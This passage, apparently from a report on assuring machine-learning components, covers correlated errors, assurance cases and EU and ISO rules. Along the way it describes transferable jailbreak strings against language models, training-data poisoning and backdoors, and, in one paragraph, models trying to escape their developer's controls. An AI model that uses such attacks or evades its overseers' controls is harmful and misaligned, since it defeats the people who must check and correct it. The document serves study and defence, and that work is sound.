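Using language models from different suppliers or with different architectures reduces shared errors only a little. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company was associated with 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed on errors about 40 per cent of the time, three times the chance level. More accurate models also agreed more on errors. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression implies about 14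 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A carmaker that replaces two mediocre detectors with two excellent ones might therefore gain less from having a pair than it expects.

Differences in data and training method seem to matter more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared image classifiers that differed in their training settings, architecture, training method or data. The more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. Combining two very different networks, each about 76.5 per cent accurate on ImageNet, raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent. That removes almost a third of the errors, which is useful but far less than would be expected if the networks failed independently.

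Using different sensors removes some shared causes of failure completely, since darkness that blinds a camera doesn't affect a lidar. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument applies to physical failures of the sensors but not to design faults in the processing behind them. If developers train the camera and lidar networks on data without wheelchairs, both may miss a wheelchair user.

The clearest measured effect in a car comes from adding a component that uses a different physical principle and no learning. Bansal and colleagues' geometric lidar guard, for example, prevented every crash when the learned system ignored an obstacle in the car's lane. But the researchers injected that fault into the learned part only, so the result doesn't show how often both parts would fail together. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have little doubt that diverse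 systems are generally more reliable, but they consider the benefit difficult to demonstrate in any particular case and its size difficult to estimate.

### One attack on several models

An attacker who can't inspect a detector can train a substitute, find an image that fools it, and try that image on the original. This is called a *transfer attack*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that such images often fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on a different part of the data. So the differences in architecture and training data that designers rely on to make accidental errors less alike may not stop an attack.

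How well an attack transfers depends on its strength and on what the models have in common. A vote among sibling networks would have stopped many of the weakest attacks that Crawford and colleagues tested, but few of the stronger ones.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked in about 66 per cent of cases on Google's PaLM 2, more often on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and in only 2 per cent of cases on Anthropic's Claude 2. The open models came from the Vicuna family, whose developers had trained them on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. If so, two models from different companies can share a weakness because one learned from the other's output.

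An attacker who knows about the redundancy can also search for an input that fools all the components at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, and found that combining several weak defences gave little extra protection. Using different kinds of sensor may not prevent such attacks either. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects whose shape hid them from a learned camera detector and a learned lidar detector at the same time. The attack succeeded in over 90 per cent of cases, and in a driving simulator the car hit the object every time.

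Diversity still makes attacks harder. A printed pattern doesn't affect lidar, so these attackers had to change the shape of a solid object.

### Training with malicious participants

Most redundant systems are designed on the assumption that components fail by accident. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) dropped this assumption in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors who may send different lies to different colleagues. Engineers have since used the word *Byzantine* for components that may behave in any way, including the most damaging one.

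The idea applies to training that many computers share. Each computer, or *worker*, calculates a gradient from its own data, and a server averages the gradients and adjusts the model. Suppose five workers report these values for one weight:

$$0.9,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.1,\quad 1.2,\quad -100.$$

The average is about −19, so a single bad value reverses the direction of the adjustment. The median is 1.0, whether the −100 came from a flipped bit or a saboteur. *Byzantine-resilient aggregation* replaces the average with a rule such as the median.

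Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that no fixed weighted average (with a non-zero weight for every worker) can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Such a worker can always choose a value that cancels the others and produces any result it wants. Their alternative, *Krum*, selects one worker's gradient:

1. For each gradient, the server measures the squared distances to all the others.
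2. It adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest, where $n$ is the number of workers and $f$ the number that may be malicious.
3. It uses the gradient with the smallest total.

The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so ten workers can tolerate up to three malicious ones, whatever those three send. If anyone can register as a worker, one attacker can exceed that limit by registering a thousand times. The limit can also be exceeded if all the workers install the same compromised software update, which may leave none of them honest.

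Honest workers also need clean data. An attacker who publishes poisoned documents on the web doesn't have to control any worker, because honest workers will download the documents and compute correct gradients from them.

Malicious workers can do damage by staying inconspicuous, even when there are fewer of them than the permitted number. Honest workers' gradients always differ because each worker sees different examples. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the malicious workers all shifted their values in the same harmful direction, but by less than this normal variation. This halved the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model when 20 per cent of the workers were corrupted. The malicious workers could also plant a backdoor without lowering accuracy.

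This gets worse when honest workers have very different data. Suppose five fleets train a pedestrian detector together, four in sunny cities and one in northern Norway. The Norwegian fleet's gradients push the model towards recognising people in snow, so they look like outliers, and a robust rule may discard them at every step. The finished model could then detect pedestrians poorly in snow even though nobody attacked it.

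Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that existing rules can fail in this way. To fix this, they average the gradients in small random groups and apply the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from each other. The Norwegian data then has some influence in every round. But a malicious worker spoils the average of its whole group, so the method tolerates fewer malicious workers.

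No rule can remove the difficulty completely, because a saboteur can send exactly the gradients that an honest fleet with unusual data would send, and a server that receives only gradients has to treat the two the same way.

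## Should assurance rest on the model or on the system around it?

Tests, proofs, monitors and redundant sensors all leave gaps, and a carmaker still has to decide whether together they justify selling the car. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to this decision. Engineers who take the *trustworthiness* perspective seek confidence in the learned component itself, through careful training, analysis and internal safeguards. Engineers who take the *dependability* perspective assume that the component may do anything, and seek confidence in the guards and backups around it. Most projects fall in between, depending on how much their engineers rely on the model to behave well.

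### The case for distrusting the model

Testing can't demonstrate the low failure rates that aircraft software needs, and nobody understands neural networks well enough to provide the missing assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the parts they understand instead, as they did earlier when they used commercial software of uncertain origin.

This works best when a conventional instrument can measure what matters. Suppose a network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary. As with the Simplex switch, this guard works regardless of why the network steered that way, although an attacker could still fake the navigation signal. Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the task, for example by running a shuttle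 bus on a closed track so that it doesn't have to recognise other road users.

On a public road, the guard has to locate people, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is difficult without machine learning. Perception can fail even when the sensors work. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that treats all objects alike would avoid this problem, but it might brake hard for a cardboard box.

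Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs for a system like this. The table shows six of them.

| What the designers add to the learned system | Can anyone assure the result? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A safety check that uses the same picture of the road | No, because it misses whatever the picture lacks |
| The same check, with two different perception systems building the picture | Weakly |
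| A conventional backup guard with its own simple view of the road | Yes, but it may intervene often and abruptly |
| The two-perception check and the backup guard together | Yes, and the backup intervenes less often |
| Several backup guards, each for one kind of situation | Yes, with fewer false alarms |

The fifth design uses layers of guards. A guard that uses machine learning monitors the main system, and a simpler, conventional guard monitors both. Nuclear power stations are layered in a similar way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, and the other two keep it from acting too often.

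The last design divides driving into very narrow operating domains, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *micro-ODDs*. In traffic, a guard may need only forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, the guard has to see further ahead, so it might use cameras with conventional image processing and slow the car early. Another component has to recognise the current situation and select the matching guard. They think this component could be simple enough to assure, but it would also give an attacker a new target.

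### The case for assuring the model

A guard can prevent an accident only if it detects the danger in time and has a safe response. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an American study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and many of these are not forward collisions. They also cite tests in which current automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A better model can reduce every kind of failure, including those that no guard covers.

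Dong and colleagues defend assuring the model as part of a case for the whole system. They start from the risk that people would tolerate from the system, for example no more than from a human doing the same job, and work backwards to each component's allowable failure rate. If people would tolerate the car hitting a pedestrian in at most one of a million encounters, and the lidar guard fails to correct one in a hundred of the detector's misses, then the detector may miss one person in 10,000. Without the guard, it could miss only one in a million. Engineers still need evidence of the detector's actual failure rate, which Dong and colleagues estimate by dividing the inputs into cells.

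They argue that engineers usually need to know what proportion of inputs cause a failure rather than whether any input does, because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. This is reasonable for accidental faults but not for attacks, because an attacker may need only one failing input.

Proposals for *guaranteed safe AI* combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, object that this covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering and leaves out hazard analysis, the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall assurance case. They report that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to verify software against its requirements, and that engineers have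 traced all the software failures involved to the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements didn't deal with a fault in a single sensor.

The aircraft record may be weak evidence about neural networks, though, because aircraft engineers verify software mainly by code review, static analysis and testing, and nobody can review a network's weights like code. A proof would fill that gap, but it would provide little assurance if its model of the world left out skateboarders, for example.

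The guard seems the best basis for the claim that the example car won't run into a stationary obstacle, with evidence about the detector used to show that the guard will rarely have to act. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is a harder case, because the lidar guard gives no guarantee there. The carmaker then has to rely on the model more than Bloomfield and Rushby would like.

### Claims, argument and evidence

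Whichever approach the carmaker prefers, it has to explain why its evidence is sufficient. This explanation is called an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* when it is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops in time". Evidence consists of test results, proofs and other facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. Together they usually form a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

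*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a six-stage method for developers of learned components. Each stage ends with a written argument. Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK and produced 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, even though the system only drives on a simulated country road with at most one pedestrian.

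| AMLAS stage | What the developers have to show | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the learned component | Traced missed pedestrians and ghost braking to the detector |
| 2. Safety requirements | What the model must achieve, in measurable terms | Set limits on misses, false detections, position errors and speed |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Simulated people at 10 to 100 metres and compared their age and sex with Swedish accident figures |
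| 4. Learning | The trained model meets the requirements on internal test data | Tested it on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model also meets them on data that had no influence on training | Tested it on 208,884 images of other figures |
| 6. Deployment | The component works inside the whole system | Ran 38 driving scenarios, then repeated them with random variations |

AMLAS focuses on the model but doesn't treat it in isolation. Hawkins and colleagues let developers demand less of the model where a conventional component provides a backup. They also explicitly assume that the safety requirements from the first stage are correct, and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If the requirements omit people lying in the road, a developer can complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

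Even the model-centred case for SMIRK depended on a monitor, because the detector alone failed one of its requirements. On the internal test data, the detector produced false detections in 0.42 per cent of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1 per cent. Adding the monitor, which compares each image with the training data, cut the rate to 0.012 per cent but caused the system to miss 20 more pedestrians.

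### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one plausible. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step to be *deductive*, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This usually requires extra claims, called side claims. If engineers argue that a car is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C, they also need evidence that there are no other hazards. If they can't close a gap in the argument, they have to record it and justify accepting it.

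A gap of this kind is easy to find in SMIRK's last stage. Borg and colleagues list six pedestrian figures, five walking directions and several other variables, which together give 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios, which they say cover every pair of values. But the figures and directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them. Only one of the six figures walks straight towards the car. Anyone who had to support the side claim "these scenarios cover every pair" would probably have noticed that some pairs were missing.

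Assurance 2.0 also changes how engineers weigh evidence. They should estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true ($p$) and if it were false ($q$). One measure of the difference is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}.$$

It is close to 1 for strong evidence in favour of the claim, close to 0 for evidence that fits whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting exact numbers into it, since a rough "high" or "low" is often enough.

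Engineers must also search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The case is finished when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the conclusion.

Koopman objects that an assurance case for a self-driving car can't be deductive, because the car operates in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the steps can still be deductive if the engineers state which elements they don't fully understand, and then monitor these or accept the risk. For instance, a carmaker could claim that its cars stay at least a metre away from pedestrians and count how often they come closer. Frequent violations would be a warning, before anyone is hurt, that part of the case is wrong. Such monitoring only helps with doubts that the engineers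 have already identified.

### A small case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the carmaker wants to claim that, while the brakes work, its car fails to stop for a stationary pedestrian in at most one of 10,000 encounters. It could support this with five smaller claims:

1. The car stops in time if the detector reports the person in at least one of the 13 images before the last possible braking point. The evidence is a calculation and a series of brake tests.
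2. The detector misses the person in all 13 images in at most one of 10,000 test encounters. The evidence is 29,956 encounters without such a failure, which gives 95 per cent confidence.
3. The test encounters are representative of those on the road.
4. The car runs the same software and weights as the tested version. The evidence is a cryptographic fingerprint.
5. Nothing else can prevent the car from stopping. The evidence is a hazard analysis.

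The third claim is probably the weakest. If the tests took place in a simulator, a detector that breaks the limit there would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. A good detector might pass 95 per cent of the time, so the measure above is at least 0.9, and the tests are strong evidence about the simulator. Now consider the claim that the detector meets the limit on real roads. A detector that fails on real roads might still pass the simulation 80 per cent of the time, because the simulator lacks whatever confuses it. The measure falls to about 0.09. (The 95 and 80 per cent are invented.)

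SMIRK's results also show why the second claim has to be about encounters rather than single images. With the extra check switched on, the detector missed 193 of about 101,500 pedestrians within 80 metres. More than one miss occurred in 239 sequences of five images, compared with about four expected if the misses had been independent. All 193 missed pedestrians were within 50 metres, where the example car has to detect them. Borg and colleagues found lower accuracy for partly hidden pedestrians, and this may be part of the reason.

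An attacker can break the case more directly with a printed pattern that works at every distance. The second claim is then irrelevant, because the test encounters contained no such pattern. The fifth claim also fails unless the hazard analysis covered attacks.

### Do accidents and attacks belong in one argument?

In *hazard analysis*, engineers start from a harm and look for ways the system could cause it. In HAZOP, a common method, they go through the system's outputs and consider what happens if each is late, wrong or absent. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased". In *threat analysis*, analysts usually start from possible attackers and consider what those attackers want, what they can reach and how they might use it. If separate teams do the two analyses, each may assume the other has dealt with the printed pattern.

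Joint methods avoid this by starting from the harm in both cases. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. Young and Leveson (2014) extended it to security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, and the extension is known as STPA-Sec. For the example car, the analysis might begin like this:

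| Dangerous braking behaviour | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian | The training data lacked dusk | Someone wears a printed pattern |
| Braking with nobody there | The detector mistakes an animal for a person | Someone puts a life-size photograph in the road |
| Braking too late | The processor overheats and slows down | An intruder floods the car's internal network |
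| Releasing the brakes too soon | The person moves out of the camera's view | An intruder sends a false "all clear" |

One remedy can address both causes listed in a row. If the car keeps braking until it stops, neither the camera's narrow view nor the false message can make it release the brakes too soon.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". This holds when an attacker can reach something that the safety argument depends on. In the small case above, an intruder who can change both the weights and the stored fingerprint invalidates the fourth claim and makes every test worthless. Not every vulnerability affects safety. A thief who copies the training images violates confidentiality but does not change how the car brakes. A guard may also contain the effects of a compromised detector.

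A single argument therefore seems better than two, but it shouldn't combine accidents and attacks into one probability, because nobody can estimate how often attacks will happen. Nuclear engineers design for a stated worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can also design for a stated worst-case attacker. The carmaker could give a failure rate for accidents and add that the car withstands an attacker who has a copy of the weights and can print patterns, but can't break into the car. If the car doesn't withstand that attacker, the assurance case at least shows this.

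Safety and security can still conflict when software has to change quickly. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the program that unpacks the camera images, which intruders could use to take over the car's computer. The repaired program rounds some brightness values differently, so the network receives slightly different images and the results of the 29,956 test encounters no longer apply. Repeating them takes three weeks if each encounter takes a minute. Until then, the carmaker has to choose between a tested version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without valid tests. The update itself can also cause harm. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers.

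The carmaker can reduce the conflict in advance. It could keep the software that communicates with the outside world on a separate computer, so that most security updates don't affect the detector. It could also run recorded camera data through the old and new versions. If the images that reach the network are identical, most of the old evidence still applies.

### Language models without a fixed purpose

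Hazard analysis requires knowing what the system is for. An application that gives medical advice doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests and concentrate on the risk of wrong advice. But the company that trained the underlying language model doesn't know all the ways the model will be used. Even a request to rewrite a text could come from someone improving their English or from a plagiarist.

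Lee and colleagues give further reasons why traditional safety cases fit these models badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and sometimes only after release. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than an existing system or human process that nobody certified. The supplier may also replace the model without the application's owner knowing, leaving a safety case that no longer describes the system in use.

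Some recent safety cases argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do a particular harmful thing, such as carry out a cyberattack. Lee and colleagues cite a published template for this *inability argument*. The evidence is that testers tried to make the model do it and failed, but as with any red-teaming, they may have missed a method that works. Further training or new tools can also give the model the missing ability. Lee and colleagues want developers to connect the claims to continuing measurements and update the safety case whenever the model changes.

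Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call the alignment of opaque models intractable and recommend external checks. These work well when a conventional tool can verify the model's output, such as a program or a plan. The check doesn't depend on how the model produced the output, so it protects against both accidental errors and planted backdoors, as long as the tool's specification is complete. For advice or strategy there is usually no such tool, and the checker would probably have to be another AI system.

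Developers also train models to follow written principles, with a second AI system judging the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse. They concede that it seems rather effective, but object that nobody can predict when it will fail.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against relying only on the system around the model. A guard for a pedestrian detector has to catch mistakes, but OpenAI's controls had to contain models that were looking for a way out. Engineers can't treat such a model as an ordinary unreliable part, because its failures may be aimed at the guard. It therefore becomes more important to assure what the model tends to do, although this is hard.

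Whichever approach developers take, the effort they put into assurance should match the possible harm. Bloomfield and Rushby report that assurance typically costs more than development for the most critical aircraft software. They consider red-teaming far too weak for risks that the people who use it describe as catastrophic.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson warned that confirmation bias leads people who have to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases work.

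Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes a severe example of a failed safety case. A British military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk.

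Bloomfield and Rushby accept that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive late, so Assurance 2.0 builds doubt into every step. Engineers can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. These measures respond directly to Leveson's criticism, but they are supported by reasoning and practical experience, not by a comparison of accident rates.

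Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and industries that introduce safety cases usually change other things at the same time. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that other industries moved from fixed rules to assurance cases after hard experience, because rules written in advance can't cover the hazards of each particular system. Their argument explains why engineers wanted assurance cases but doesn't measure what the cases achieved.

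SMIRK offers a little evidence for both sides. Its developers formally inspected their documents but still published a coverage claim that one multiplication disproves. However, because they published the whole safety case, an outsider can find the mistake.

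## What do standards and law require?

A carmaker can choose how to argue that its detector is safe, but laws and technical standards influence what it has to show. Most of them deal with accidents and attacks separately, which is awkward for a learned component because the same weakness can lead to both.

### Two paragraphs of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* AI systems, which include many that protect people's health and safety. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows, paragraph 4 deals with faults and paragraph 5 with attacks:

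| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with measures that suit the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational measures, possibly redundancy with backup or fail-safe plans | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
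| Named dangers | Interaction with people and other systems; feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws |

Suppose the pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from a detector. The failure falls under paragraph 4 if a fashion designer drew the pattern without knowing its effect, and under paragraph 5 if someone designed it to fool detectors. The *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to comply with both paragraphs, so it doesn't need to predict who will wear the jacket, but it does need different evidence for each paragraph.

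The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits some attacks badly. Nobody needs permission to walk past a camera in a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern, though paragraph 5 presumably covers this attack because it names adversarial examples. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers an employee who poisons the training data, since that person may be authorised and is arguably not a third party. A model that breaks out of its own developer's controls isn't a third party either, so if such a system were high-risk, paragraph 4 would apply more naturally to the failure.

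Article 15 mentions redundancy only for faults and doesn't mention diversity, so three identical detectors might count as redundancy. It sets no numerical limits. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

### Later dates, unfinished standards and an exemption for cars

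The European Union's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

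The missing documents are *harmonised standards*. Once the EU has officially published a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have planned separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity, which keeps the division in Article 15. After the Omnibus entered into force, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) described many of the technical standards as still under development.

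Providers can also meet the cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with software. The new clause, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, treats AI systems that satisfy certain conditions of that Act as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The preamble limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration about passwords and software updates would therefore not show whether a detector withstands poisoned training data, and it has no bearing on paragraph 4.

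Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules apply, it may go on selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The preamble doesn't explain whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which matters a great deal for learned components.

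Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the example car. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, motor vehicles, civil aviation and railways are in a group of products for which the Act relies on sector laws. The EU expects to add corresponding AI requirements to those laws "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but AI requirements for machines have to apply by 2 August 2028.

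The legal position would be different if a city mounted the same detector at a crossing to keep the traffic lights red while someone is in the road. The Act's listed uses include safety components for managing road traffic, so Article 15 would probably apply to a new system of this kind from December 2027.

### Four standards for one detector

The binding rules for cars are those of *type approval*, the process by which an authority approves a model for sale. Since July 2026, EU law has required new cars to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. UN Regulation No. 152 describes the track tests, which use a pedestrian dummy. These tests can show that a car has a basic ability to brake, but they include far too few runs to demonstrate a low failure rate. UN Regulation No. 155, also binding in the EU, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life,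 including risks from suppliers.

The more detailed engineering standards are voluntary, although carmakers often demand them in contracts and a court may treat them as the state of the art:

- *ISO 26262* (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including broken hardware and faulty software.
- *ISO 21448* (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate for some situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse.
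- *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering.
- *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers safety-related AI in vehicles. It adapts and extends the two safety standards for AI, and deals with inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

Four failures of the detector show how the standards fit together:

| Why the detector misses someone | Main standard | Where responsibility is unclear |
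|---|---|---|
| A cosmic ray flips a bit in the weights | ISO 26262 | If an attacker caused the flip, ISO/SAE 21434 applies |
| The training data lacked skateboarders | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Both cover the gap in the data |
| Someone wears a pattern designed to fool the detector | ISO/SAE 21434, with some difficulty | The attacker never touches the car's electronics |
| A labelling company marked 300 children as traffic cones | ISO/PAS 8800 | If someone did it on purpose, the tampering happened outside the car |

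The overlap in the second row does little harm, because two teams that both look for missing skateboarders will at worst duplicate some work. The printed pattern is a bigger problem. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so the safety team may leave the pattern to the security team. The security team can include it in its threat analysis, but its usual remedies, encryption and authentication, don't help because they only guarantee that the pattern reaches the network unaltered. The people who could retrain the detector or add a second sensor work on perception, under ISO 21448.

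The ISO standards only partly cover the poisoned labels. ISO/SAE 21434 concentrates on systems in or on the vehicle. Engineers may consider outside systems, such as a labelling company's server, but these are beyond the standard's scope. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the quality of training data, but checks designed to find careless labels may miss ones chosen to escape notice. Regulation No. 155 partly fills the gap through its rules on suppliers. A carmaker would still do well to make one person responsible for the training data, whether the errors in it are accidental or deliberate.

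The standards also measure risk in different units. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 10⁸ hours. Under ISO 21448, engineers set their own acceptance criteria and justify them. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. This resembles the measure of effort that Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993. There is no sound way to add a failure rate per hour to a rating of attack effort, which is another reason to keep the two separate in an assurance case.

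ISO 26262 can't simply be extended to cover attacks, because it grades each hazard partly by *exposure*, meaning how often the car is in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. Most drivers may rarely encounter a pedestrian crossing an unlit road, but an attacker can create that situation.

### Aircraft and industrial machines

Aviation has a similar division. Engineers traditionally develop aircraft software under DO-178C and deal with deliberate interference under a separate standard, DO-326A. Neither standard is law, but aviation authorities accept them as a way to comply with binding rules, and a manufacturer may propose another way.

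DO-178C expects engineers to trace requirements down to the code, but such tracing is of little use for a neural network. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Delseny and colleagues include members of its working group. Like DO-178C, the new standard would be binding only if an authority adopted it or a manufacturer committed to it.

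The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them, and in November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Neither the guidance nor the proposal is binding. The Omnibus legally requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. This is weaker than applying Article 15 directly to aircraft.

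IEC 61508 is the basic functional-safety standard for industrial equipment. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) discusses how to use AI in safety functions and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows which methods would be enough for the third. A deep network that recognises pedestrians can't belong to the first class, because nobody can fully specify or review it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, but a technical specification is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

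### Who has to report what?

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* by the harm it involves, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists four kinds of harm: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The definition includes indirect harm, such as harm that results when a person acts on a wrong recommendation from the system.

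According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Vehicles have their own rules because the Act exempts them.

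| Rule | What has to be reported | Recipient | Deadline | Only for attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and a national response team | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 | Yes |
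| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe security incident | The same | The same | Not necessarily |
| EU type approval | Vehicle that poses a serious risk | Approval and market surveillance authorities | Immediately | No |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Results of security monitoring, including new attacks | Approval authority or its technical service | At least once a year | Mostly |

For some systems built on their own general-purpose AI models, developers report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Where another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting, Article 73 may require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and released a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft also covers the overlap with other reporting laws,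 according to Latham & Watkins (2025).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only parts of another chapter. But those parts contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and systems sold before those rules take effect are mostly exempt from the Act until their design changes. In practice, the reporting duty therefore seems likely to begin when the postponed rules take effect.

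### Reporting before the cause is known

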